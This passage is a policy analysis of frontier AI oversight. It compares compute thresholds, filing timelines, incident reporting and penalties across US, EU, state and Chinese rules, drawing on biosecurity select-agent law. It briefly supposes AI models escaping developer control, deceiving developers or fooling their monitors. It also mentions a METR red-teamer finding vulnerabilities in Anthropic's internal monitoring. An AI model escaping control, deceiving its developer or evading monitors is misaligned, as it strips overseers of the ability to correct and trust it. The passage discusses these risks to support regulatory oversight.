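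Officials also remove agents from the list in the Code of Federal Regulations, as they did with *Brucella* in changes that took effect in January 2025. If the Texas A&M accident happened today, the laboratory would not have to report it under these rules. But the removal lightens the burden considerably, because the three listed *Brucella* species had been the agents most often registered with the CDC.

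Laboratories can also do dangerous work without a select agent. In 2009 GAO found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, because only those holding select agents had to register. Other institutions discover that they have been holding select agents without knowing it. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes a proposed new form for reporting these discoveries, at least 100 of which have occurred in unregistered facilities since 2003.

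Inspection did not keep up with the programme's early growth. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of high-containment laboratories registered with the CDC rose from 415 to 1,362, while the number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28. That raised the average from about 17 laboratories per inspector to about 49.

Critics have long worried that the cost and complexity of the rules discourage legitimate research, and the government created Tier 1 partly to reserve the strictest measures for the most dangerous agents. The evidence on the burden is mixed. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, but the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. USDA (2012) reported that the number of institutions registered for one *Brucella* species rose from 123 to 168 in the programme's first decade. Neither count includes scientists who chose another subject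 to avoid the paperwork.

The benefit is equally hard to measure. The absence of reported thefts could mean that the rules deter thieves, that few people have tried, or that some thefts went unnoticed. *Pathogen Security* acknowledges this difficulty and suggests a more modest benefit, that continuous monitoring helps laboratories maintain their security.

### What carries over to training runs

The trigger for registration is the hardest part of the select agent rules to copy for AI. A test can show whether a laboratory has the plague bacterium, but a planned AI model has no abilities to test yet, so a law has to rely on a proxy such as training compute. A laboratory's certificate also covers one location, whereas a developer can spread a training run over several data centres and control it from somewhere else.

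Approval of specific experiments would be hard to adapt to AI training for a similar reason. A scientist who makes a pathogen resistant to a drug does so deliberately, and officials can judge the plan in advance. A frontier model can acquire a dangerous skill from general training without anyone intending it. A short list of restricted experiments would miss such cases, though it could cover training meant to produce a dangerous skill.

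Theft can be hard to detect for both pathogens and AI models. Someone can copy a model's parameters and leave the original in place. Pathogens reproduce, and intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could easily take a small quantity of an agent and grow it in another laboratory. An inventory of vials might not reveal the theft, so the programme also controls who can enter the room and logs each visit. AI developers could do the same for the computers that store a model's parameters.

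In some ways AI would be easier to oversee than select agents. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 rule to cover at most 15 companies, compared with 230 institutions registered under the select agent program, and a cluster of 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than a vial. But inspectors at a data centre could not tell what the chips were computing by looking at them. They would need the developer's logs and someone able to interpret them.

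Two-stage incident reporting would transfer to frontier AI almost unchanged. It lets an institution give a warning before it understands what happened, and sets a deadline for the explanation. Under a rule like the one for laboratories, OpenAI would have told the Australian government about the Medicare breach on the day the company discovered it, instead of a month later, and sent a fuller account within a week.

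A Responsible Official could also be useful at AI companies. New York will require large AI developers to name a contact for official inquiries, but that person needs no power over the company's research. An equivalent of the laboratory official would need the authority to stop a test, search the logs and report an incident without waiting for the company's lawyers to agree. Appointing someone would not be enough by itself. Texas A&M had a Responsible Official, and many of the inspector general's allegations were that the official had neglected required duties. Laboratory staff can now report concerns anonymously to the inspectors general of both departments, but these hotlines have received at most five reports a year since 2015.

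## Compute thresholds and the training runs they miss

The select agent rules list pathogens by name, whereas the 2023 US order, the EU AI Act and the state laws use training compute as a proxy for danger. The proxy works only if developers count compute the same way and dangerous models keep needing a lot of it. In December 2026, each condition looks less likely to hold than it did when governments chose their thresholds.

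### What each law counts

When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, so it hardly mattered how a law treated the rest. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. They generate synthetic training data and use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI finds that regulations often leave out the compute used for these methods.

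| | 2023 order and 2024 proposal | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Stages counted | Pre-training and later training | All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities | Original run, fine-tuning and other material changes |
| Generating synthetic data | No specific rule | Counted, unless the data are public | No specific rule |
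| Training the larger model in distillation | No specific rule | Not counted | No specific rule |
| When the developer must estimate | When planning a run for the next six months | Before the large pre-training run | No set date, but a developer's status can depend on its intentions when the run starts |

New York took its definition from California. The first version of its RAISE Act had also covered some smaller, distilled models. The Reason Foundation puts the minimum cost for these models at $5 million.

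The treatment of synthetic data can matter a lot. For example, suppose a developer has a model with one trillion active parameters, which took 3.1 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on that text.

- Training the small model takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations.
- Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 operations.

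Under the EU guidelines, the total is 2.3 × 10^25 operations, almost all of it from generating the text, so the small model needs a notice. If the developer published the text, the total would fall to 3 × 10^24 and the model would not need a notice. In either case, the developer does not count the 3.1 × 10^26 operations used to train the larger model, although much of the small model's ability comes from that model.

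The European Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Excluding research is practical because a developer could not sensibly divide years of it among its models, but that research allows later models to stay below the threshold.

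The EU requires a company that modifies someone else's model to give notice if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the trillion-parameter model, that limit is about 10^26 operations. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification could therefore require a notice only because the original developer kept its compute secret. SB 53 sets no minimum size for modifications, so it is less clear when a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model becomes a frontier developer itself.

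### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) made an early case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a title Erben and colleagues also used for their later study. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. No other metric they considered had all of these advantages.

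Compute thresholds also exempt small developers, because large runs are expensive. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A university laboratory will not cross a threshold that high by accident, and it can tell without legal advice that the law does not apply to it.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would be subject to notification and further scrutiny, and test results would then help determine what precautions it needed. They also advised regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics as the technology changed.

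Notification suits this approach well, since a developer loses little by sending a short notice, even if the law did not need to cover it. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, because officials will not examine a model they have not heard of.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that the compute threshold already misses important models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

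One commenter on the post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold still covers the company's most capable models but misses many of the next most capable.

The disclosure affects the three thresholds differently:

- **The 2024 US proposal.** Anthropic would not have had to report most of these training runs as such, although owning a large enough computing cluster would have triggered a report anyway.
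- **California and New York.** One run above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply to frontier models. If a smaller model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.
- **The EU.** A model between 10^25 and 10^26 still needs a notice. Kaplan's upper limit does not settle how many of the models were also below 10^25.

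Regulators should also be wary of using outside estimates to enforce a threshold. An official who relied on the public figures could have accused Anthropic of failing to report models that were below the threshold.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company needs a great deal of compute to find efficient methods, even if the final run that uses them is small. Training-run thresholds cover the compute used in the final run and largely exclude the compute used in research.

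### The arithmetic of efficiency

A fixed threshold misses more models each year because developers learn to get the same result with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on a single scale to compare models over time, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a result first needs C₀ operations and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

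C = C₀ / g^t

With C₀ = 10^26 and g = 6, achieving the same result two years later takes 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, operations. The table also shows a slower rate because estimates of the rate are uncertain.

| Years later | Compute needed at a sixfold yearly gain | At a threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
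| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of ten in just over 15 months. By then, a developer could match a model that barely crossed the American threshold without having to notify the EU. The hypothetical run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations is further above the American threshold, but another developer could match its result with less than 10^26 operations in under eight months, and with less than 10^25 in about 23 months.

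California would have to lower its threshold to 2.8 × 10^24 operations within two years to keep covering a result that initially required 10^26. A run at the lower threshold costs about $4 million at the assumed rental price.

The calculation probably overstates how quickly small runs catch up. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A developer that shrinks its run by a factor of 36 may therefore lose some of the efficiency it expected. That would delay the problem, but even the threefold rate brings the required compute close to the EU threshold in two years.

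### Too many models above the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time as chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concludes from a separate projection that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

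This has become a dispute in Washington. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that set a threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

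Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison. Some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed limit, and may not have exceeded it at all. Sacks's point about cost is stronger, since a run of 10^25 operations would cost only about $14 million at the assumed price, which many start-ups can raise. How much this matters depends on the duties attached to the threshold, because a two-line notice would burden a start-up very little, while annual audits could be a serious expense.

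Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what the government is worried about, so no single threshold can cover both new abilities and particular dangers. If the government wants to hear about abilities that no model has had before, it should raise the threshold as the leading runs grow. If it is worried about a particular danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, it should lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to achieve, because the ability is no less dangerous when a second company acquires it.

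A law could define the threshold relative to the largest run so far, for example by covering every run within a factor of ten of it. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But developers would need to know the size of their competitors' runs, which is usually secret, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and regularly publish a new threshold.

### Spending, revenue and computing clusters

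Michigan's House Bill 4668 would set its threshold by spending instead of compute. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, if at least $5 million of that went to one model. The annual figure can capture a company that spends heavily on research to make its final runs small. But the $5 million test, like a compute threshold, could miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a result that cost $140 million would cost less than $4 million two years later. Spending is also harder to measure than compute, because a company that owns its chips and one that rents them can report very different costs for the same run.

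Revenue is a poor measure of what a company's models can do, though it is useful for judging whether the company can afford to comply. California uses it only to decide which frontier developers have extra duties, and a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing can still avoid those duties.

The 2023 order's separate trigger for computing clusters could usefully supplement a threshold for training runs. It did not depend on how efficiently a company trained its models, so it would have identified companies with the resources to run many experiments. However, it would have missed developers that rented their chips, and it would have covered data centres that trained no frontier models.

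### Capability and designation

A law could instead apply to models that reach a certain score on tests, much as the June 2026 US order relies on tests of hacking skill. Such tests are possible only once there is a working model, and they go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that models reach the top scores on most benchmarks within years or even months.

Developers can track pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while pre-training is under way, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

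The main weakness of a threshold based on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies also measure loss on different data, so lawmakers would need a standard text collection before they could set a limit. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety risks. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

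The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for extra duties without relying on a fixed formula. This could cover an efficient frontier model, but officials have to find the model first, and its developer cannot be sure in advance that the duties will apply. Designation is therefore a sensible backstop for a compute threshold, but it gives officials little early warning.

### Whether any threshold has changed

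The main thresholds have not changed since governments adopted them. The 2024 US proposal kept the order's figure of 10^26, but the proposal and the order are both now defunct. The EU presumption is still 10^25, although the Commission can adjust it and add other benchmarks.

In 2025 the Commission raised a related number, its guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model, from a lower value in its consultation draft to 10^23 operations. The draft had relied partly on models that academic and non-profit groups trained only for research, and the Commission decided these models were unrepresentative.

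California's first official review is due on 1 January 2027, and then every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include simplicity, early determination and outside verification, which all favour compute over tests of capability. But the reviewers must also consider whether the definitions reflect technological developments. Anthropic's disclosure, published four weeks before the deadline, is strong evidence that the 10^26 threshold no longer reflects them.

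## One planned training run under each regime

The hypothetical run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations is well above every threshold, so all the compute-based duties would apply. Suppose one large developer owns the 120,000 chips, operates in California, New York and Illinois, sells in Europe and China, and starts training on 22 March 2027. Suppose also that the 2024 US proposal had become law.

### From plan to release

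| Date | What the developer does | What it files |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Prepares for New York's law | New York: disclosure statement on the company |
| 15 January 2027 | Has a firm plan for a spring run | US proposal: email identifying the run and the computing cluster |
| 14 February | | US proposal: answers to the Commerce Department's questions |
| 1 March | Commits its chips and estimates the compute | |
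| 15 March | | EU: notice of 3.1 × 10^26 operations (latest date) |
| 22 March | Starts the run | |
| 15 April | Passes 10^26 operations | US proposal: second quarterly email |
| 5 June | Finishes the run | |
| 14 June | Lets its staff use the model | |
| Early July | | California and New York: summaries of any risk assessment of internal use |
| 8 July | Applies to offer the model in China | China: data description, security assessment and test accounts |
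| 15 July | | US proposal: third quarterly email, with answers on test results by 14 August |
| 2 August | | US federal: optional access for government testers |
| 8 September | Releases the model | California, New York and Illinois: public transparency reports. EU: model report, before release |
| Late September | | China: algorithm filing |

The February and August dates assume the department sends its questions the day it gets each email. The July date for China allows two months for approval, the average that Beijing officials gave.

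Without the US proposal, the developer makes only two of these filings before the run, one to New York with the company's name, owners and contacts, and one to the European Commission with the size of the run. No other filing is due for about 16 weeks, from 15 March to early July, and the whole run takes place in that time. An incident could lead to an earlier report, and officials in Brussels could ask questions. They would also have the developer's general safety framework if the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

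The US proposal would have given officials answers about security five weeks before the training run started. If the developer decided in June to keep the model for its own staff, the timeline would no longer include the release documents or either Chinese filing, but the quarterly filings would continue.

### What the filings contain

In this table, "if asked" means that the US proposal would have allowed officials to ask the question but not required them to. California and New York share a column because their documents are nearly the same, and Illinois broadly follows them.

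| Subject | 2024 US proposal | EU notice | Later EU documents | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Above 10^26, exact figure if asked | Yes, with the method | On request | No | Not listed |
| Dates | Within six months, exact dates if asked | No | On request | Release date | No |
| Purpose | If asked | No | Expected uses | Intended uses, at release | Type of service and field of use |
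| Training data | If asked | No | On request | No | Yes |
| Training method | Yes | No | On request | No | How the algorithm works |
| Expected capabilities | If asked | Only if the developer contests its classification | Test results | Risk results, at release | Officials test the model |
| Test plans | Results only | No | General approach | General approach | Assessment report and test questions |
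| Security of the model | Yes | No | General approach | General approach | Not listed |
| Internal use | If asked | No | Yes | Summary of risk assessments | Exempt |
| Ownership | Of the model's weights | No | No | Of the company, in New York only | Provider's name |

The EU notice may contain more than the table suggests, because the developer has to describe how it estimated the training compute. The developer chooses the method, which affects what the AI Office learns. An estimate based on the hardware will probably give the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run, while one based on the model will give about one trillion parameters and 52 trillion tokens.

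A select agent laboratory has to file far more than this before it starts work.

### A reviewer's questions

Suppose an official opens the file on 21 March, the day before training starts, and wants to know five things.

**What is the developer training?** The EU notice shows that the model is general-purpose and very large, but not whether the developer is aiming for a better chatbot, an agent that writes software or a model with unusual knowledge of biology. New York's statement need not mention the model at all. China's regulator will eventually get the fullest description of the training data, but only if the developer wants to sell to the public there.

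**How dangerous could it become?** The size of the run suggests that the model will be among the most capable, but doesn't indicate what it will be good at. The European Commission expects forecasts only from developers that contest their classification, and those developers have a reason to forecast low. Most developers of frontier models will have no grounds to contest theirs, so they will send no forecast.

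**How well does the developer protect it?** The US proposal would have answered this best because its questions on security were mandatory. In California and New York, the official would have to rely on the company's published framework. A Morrison Foerster lawyer told the Cybersecurity Law Report (*Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*) that companies are likely to redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports. Security details are an obvious thing to redact, so the published framework may be of little use here.

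The company does not have to state in any filing what result would halt the run. A state framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company need not promise to stop training when a model reaches one. Nonbinding federal guidance from October 2026 recommends deciding in advance when to halt a run.

Someone at the company can halt the training run, but no filing has to name that person. The company's official contact for New York may be a lawyer with no authority over research. No recipient of a filing could stop the run based on its contents alone.

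By September the official would know much more, because the developer would have a finished model and test results. The main things that no regime requires developers to report before a run starts are the plan for testing the model, the result that would stop training and the person who could stop it. The US proposal's open-ended fourth subject would have let officials ask for all three, but the published text did not require them to.

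### Proposals for fuller reports

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a much more detailed scheme. For current and upcoming runs, developers would report the model's architecture, the compute, how they collected and filtered the data, and the training objectives only to governments. They would report test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards to governments, independent experts, and other developers that filed their own reports.

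The appendices on cybersecurity and biology are the most practical part. A developer would list the data centres and software it used for training and state whether it intended the model for offensive cyber operations. It would also list all the biology-related data in the training set and any methods it used to improve particular biological skills. For the hypothetical run, an official could find out whether the 52 trillion tokens included laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, which is a far better clue to the model's risks than the compute figure.

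Three of the paper's ten writers were working at Google DeepMind, so people inside a leading developer evidently thought this level of detail was workable. But Kolt and colleagues do not settle when reports should be due. They consider a set number of days before or after release, or the point when a model reaches some level of capability or risk. A report on an "upcoming" run would need its own deadline to be of much use.

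A short paper by Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, concentrates on the period before training. It starts from voluntary commitments that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and lists eight things they could disclose:

- when training should start and end
- the expected compute
- a description of the training data
- the model's expected capabilities, and whether they will approach any risk threshold
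- how the company will monitor progress and risks during the run
- the location, owner, energy source and computing power of the cluster
- security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

The monitoring item comes closest to covering what would halt a run, because the companies had promised to continue developing a model only if the remaining risk stayed below their thresholds. But no item on the list covers who would decide to halt it.

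Belfield expects the burden to be small because a company planning such an expensive run already has the information. This is persuasive for dates, compute and location, but less so for expected capabilities, which a company may be able to forecast only roughly and may be reluctant to put in writing. Companies may also regard dates and compute as trade secrets, since competitors could use them to guess release dates and costs. Belfield would have companies give governments the information that is too sensitive to publish.

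Officials could also check the items against each other. Suppose the developer reported 3.1 × 10^26 operations and one trillion parameters, but only five trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, those parameters and tokens account for 3 × 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the reported total. There might be a good explanation, such as a great deal of reinforcement learning, but officials would know to ask for one. Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 suggests that expected capabilities are harder to check this way.

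Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cover the months when only the developer's staff are using the model. They point out that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both ask about internal use without specifying what developers should disclose. They suggest questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some are admirably concrete:

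- How long do models work without a human steering them?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the developer tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors?
- What will the developer do if it sees worrying behaviour?

With answers to these questions, an official reading the July summary could tell whether the new model was already helping to build its successor and how closely anyone was checking its work. Charnock and colleagues also want benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that the most capable models may soon reach the maximum scores on the suggested benchmarks, so the scores could be the first part of the report to stop being useful.

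### Who would read the filings

A longer report helps only if its recipient can understand it. Kolt and colleagues want recipients to have secure storage, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the Western recipients. In July 2026, its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

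That advice will matter more if the number of notices grows. If 103 to 306 models exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, as forecast, and all of them are on the European market, there will be roughly three to eight models for each current member of the safety team. Even if every proposed recruit joined that team, there would be one to four per member. The office can process a one-number notice in minutes, but reports like those Kolt and colleagues describe would need many more readers.

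Hiring is a problem as well as funding. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had attracted some top technical researchers but still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. According to Lawfare, the supply of outside evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller. Lawfare also cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

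New York's new office can charge developers for its costs but is only starting to hire. Its parent department may partly make up for the lack of staff. Michael Borgia of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the department is "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expects it to enforce the filing and fee rules vigorously, but is unsure how it will handle vaguer standards, such as which incidents count as critical. As a financial regulator, the department will certainly notice missing forms, but it needs different expertise to recognise a poor assessment of biological risk.

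In California, the cybersecurity centre that runs Cal OES's portal is a natural place to send a report about hacking, but a summary about weapons, or about a model that deceives its developer, would need other specialists.

### Confidentiality and outside checks

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to write candidly, but it also limits who can act on what they write. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) sets out the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Under that chapter, the AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose when it asks for technical documentation, and it can ask only for what is strictly necessary at the time. These limits protect trade secrets, but an official who has seen only a compute figure may struggle to explain why they need a particular detail of the training data.

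Kolt and colleagues suggest sending information to agencies by expertise, with reports on hacking going to cybersecurity specialists and reports on pathogens to biosecurity specialists. New York's sharing rules suit this better than California's. If the July summary described a new biological capability, New York could pass it to a federal specialist, but California might not be able to.

The recipients also have few ways to check what a developer tells them. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, discusses how to verify both declared and secret runs. Its suggestions include comparing different estimates of compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Comparing estimates can expose an error in a notice, but finding a secret run requires an informant or some monitoring of the hardware.

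*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes one technical method for detecting undeclared training runs. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation, which protects the company's secrets. The method would not reveal whether a declared run was dangerous, and the auditor would first have to know where the chips were.

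Outsiders can also examine the safeguards themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have listed these in a filing because it did not know about them. Of the requirements in the three state laws, Illinois's annual audits come closest to such a check.

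### Documented and intended uses

China provides the clearest evidence that officials use what companies file, because officials there send back inadequate applications. But these applications concern the release of a service, and officials review them after the training run.

In Europe, the AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The aim was to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. This use is documented, but the Commission gives no example of a practice that changed and does not separate what it learned from notices from what it learned in other ways. The information requests of August 2026 are firmer evidence that the office sorts companies by risk, because they included extra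 questions for developers of the most capable models.

There is less evidence from the United States. The Commerce Department's January 2024 survey had no visible effect on policy beyond the proposed rule. Plans in the Federal Register to use such reports for defence investment and for choosing reliable models remained proposals. California has not yet published its first annual report on incidents, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

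According to Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, advance notice helps the AI Office anticipate new models and lets developers start talking to it sooner. The notice of 15 March could serve the first purpose well, since it would give the office almost six months to prepare for a September release. But no government is known to have changed its preparations because of a particular notice or to have persuaded a developer to change a run.

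## Penalties for false, late or missing notifications

The EU can fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to 600 times the maximum California can seek for a single violation. Most fines under US federal law are smaller than California's maximum, but offenders can also face prison. Penalties can also depend on whether a developer fails to report, reports late or reports false information.

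### Missing notices

In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the official text. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer could not easily excuse itself by saying it never estimated its compute, because the Commission expects an estimate before every large run.

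The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also requires the Commission to give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening proceedings if it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. It can, for example, keep a model off the market, which a company about to launch might fear more than the fine.

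California's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report a critical safety incident or to file or publish a required document. Under the text passed by the legislature, the attorney general does not have to prove intent, but the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

New York caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The December 2025 version of the law allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

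New York's penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Under Wiley Rein's interpretation in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the attorney general's larger penalties also apply to a missing statement.

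Illinois copied these amounts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires its own disclosure statement, which large developers must renew every year instead of every two. Failing to commission the annual audit is another violation.

In all three states, smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the attorneys general can seek these penalties only from large developers.

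Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully fails to make a required report faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. General sentencing rules elsewhere in the Code let a court fine an organisation up to $200,000 for a misdemeanour of this class, or twice what it gained or others lost. The prison term is the main threat because the executive who decided to withhold the report could be jailed. But prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness, and there has been no standing duty under the Act to report training runs since the 2023 order ended.

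China's 2022 algorithm rules let officials warn a provider that has not filed. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can suspend its updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). The 2023 generative AI measures also let them suspend the service itself, which would hurt a large company far more.

The select agent rules are harsher towards people who never register. Knowingly possessing a listed pathogen without registration is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

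### Late notices

None of the AI laws sets a separate penalty scale for late notifications. In California, an incident report filed one day after the 15-day deadline violates the same provision, and carries the same maximum penalty, as one that is never filed. A court would presumably penalize the late report less, but a developer that has missed the deadline still risks little additional penalty by not reporting at all.

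The daily penalties in New York and Illinois work better in this respect because they stop growing when the developer files. In the EU, the Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years start when the conduct ends. Suppose a developer owes a notice on 15 March 2027 and sends it on 15 September. If the delay counts as continuing conduct, the Commission has until September 2032. If the developer never sends the notice, the five years may not start at all. A formal request for information restarts the period, though the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

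A late notification is harder to prove for an incident than for a training run, because officials have to show when the developer learned of the incident. Most of that evidence is in the developer's logs and messages.

### False notices

Article 101 allows a fine for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This clause follows the one on formal information requests, so a developer might argue that it does not cover a notice sent without a request. That argument probably would not help much, because a notice with a false compute figure would also fail to provide the information that Article 52 requires. An honest estimate within the Commission's 30% tolerance should not lead to a fine.

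California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

If a developer reports that its tests found no dangerous hacking ability, and the model breaks into a company a month later, the exception should protect the developer as long as the tests were sensible. It would not if staff had already seen the model do something similar and left that out of the report. The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a developer that honestly forgot to send a report. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Illinois law contain the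 same exception.

Federal law punishes false statements much more severely. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a federal matter can go to prison for up to five years, according to the statute reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Statements*. The maximum fine is at least $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation.

This law could apply to a false incident report to the White House task force, which has named no penalty for failing to report. At the federal level, a company may therefore run a greater legal risk by reporting dishonestly than by not reporting. Penalizing dishonesty is reasonable, but this difference in risk gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend saying very little.

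| Regime | Maximum sanction | State of mind | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | $10,000 ($200,000 for an organisation) or a year in prison, or both | Wilful | Federal prosecutors | Already in force, but needs a reporting order |
| Federal false-statements law | Five years in prison; fines of at least $250,000 or $500,000 | Knowing and wilful | Federal prosecutors | Already in force |
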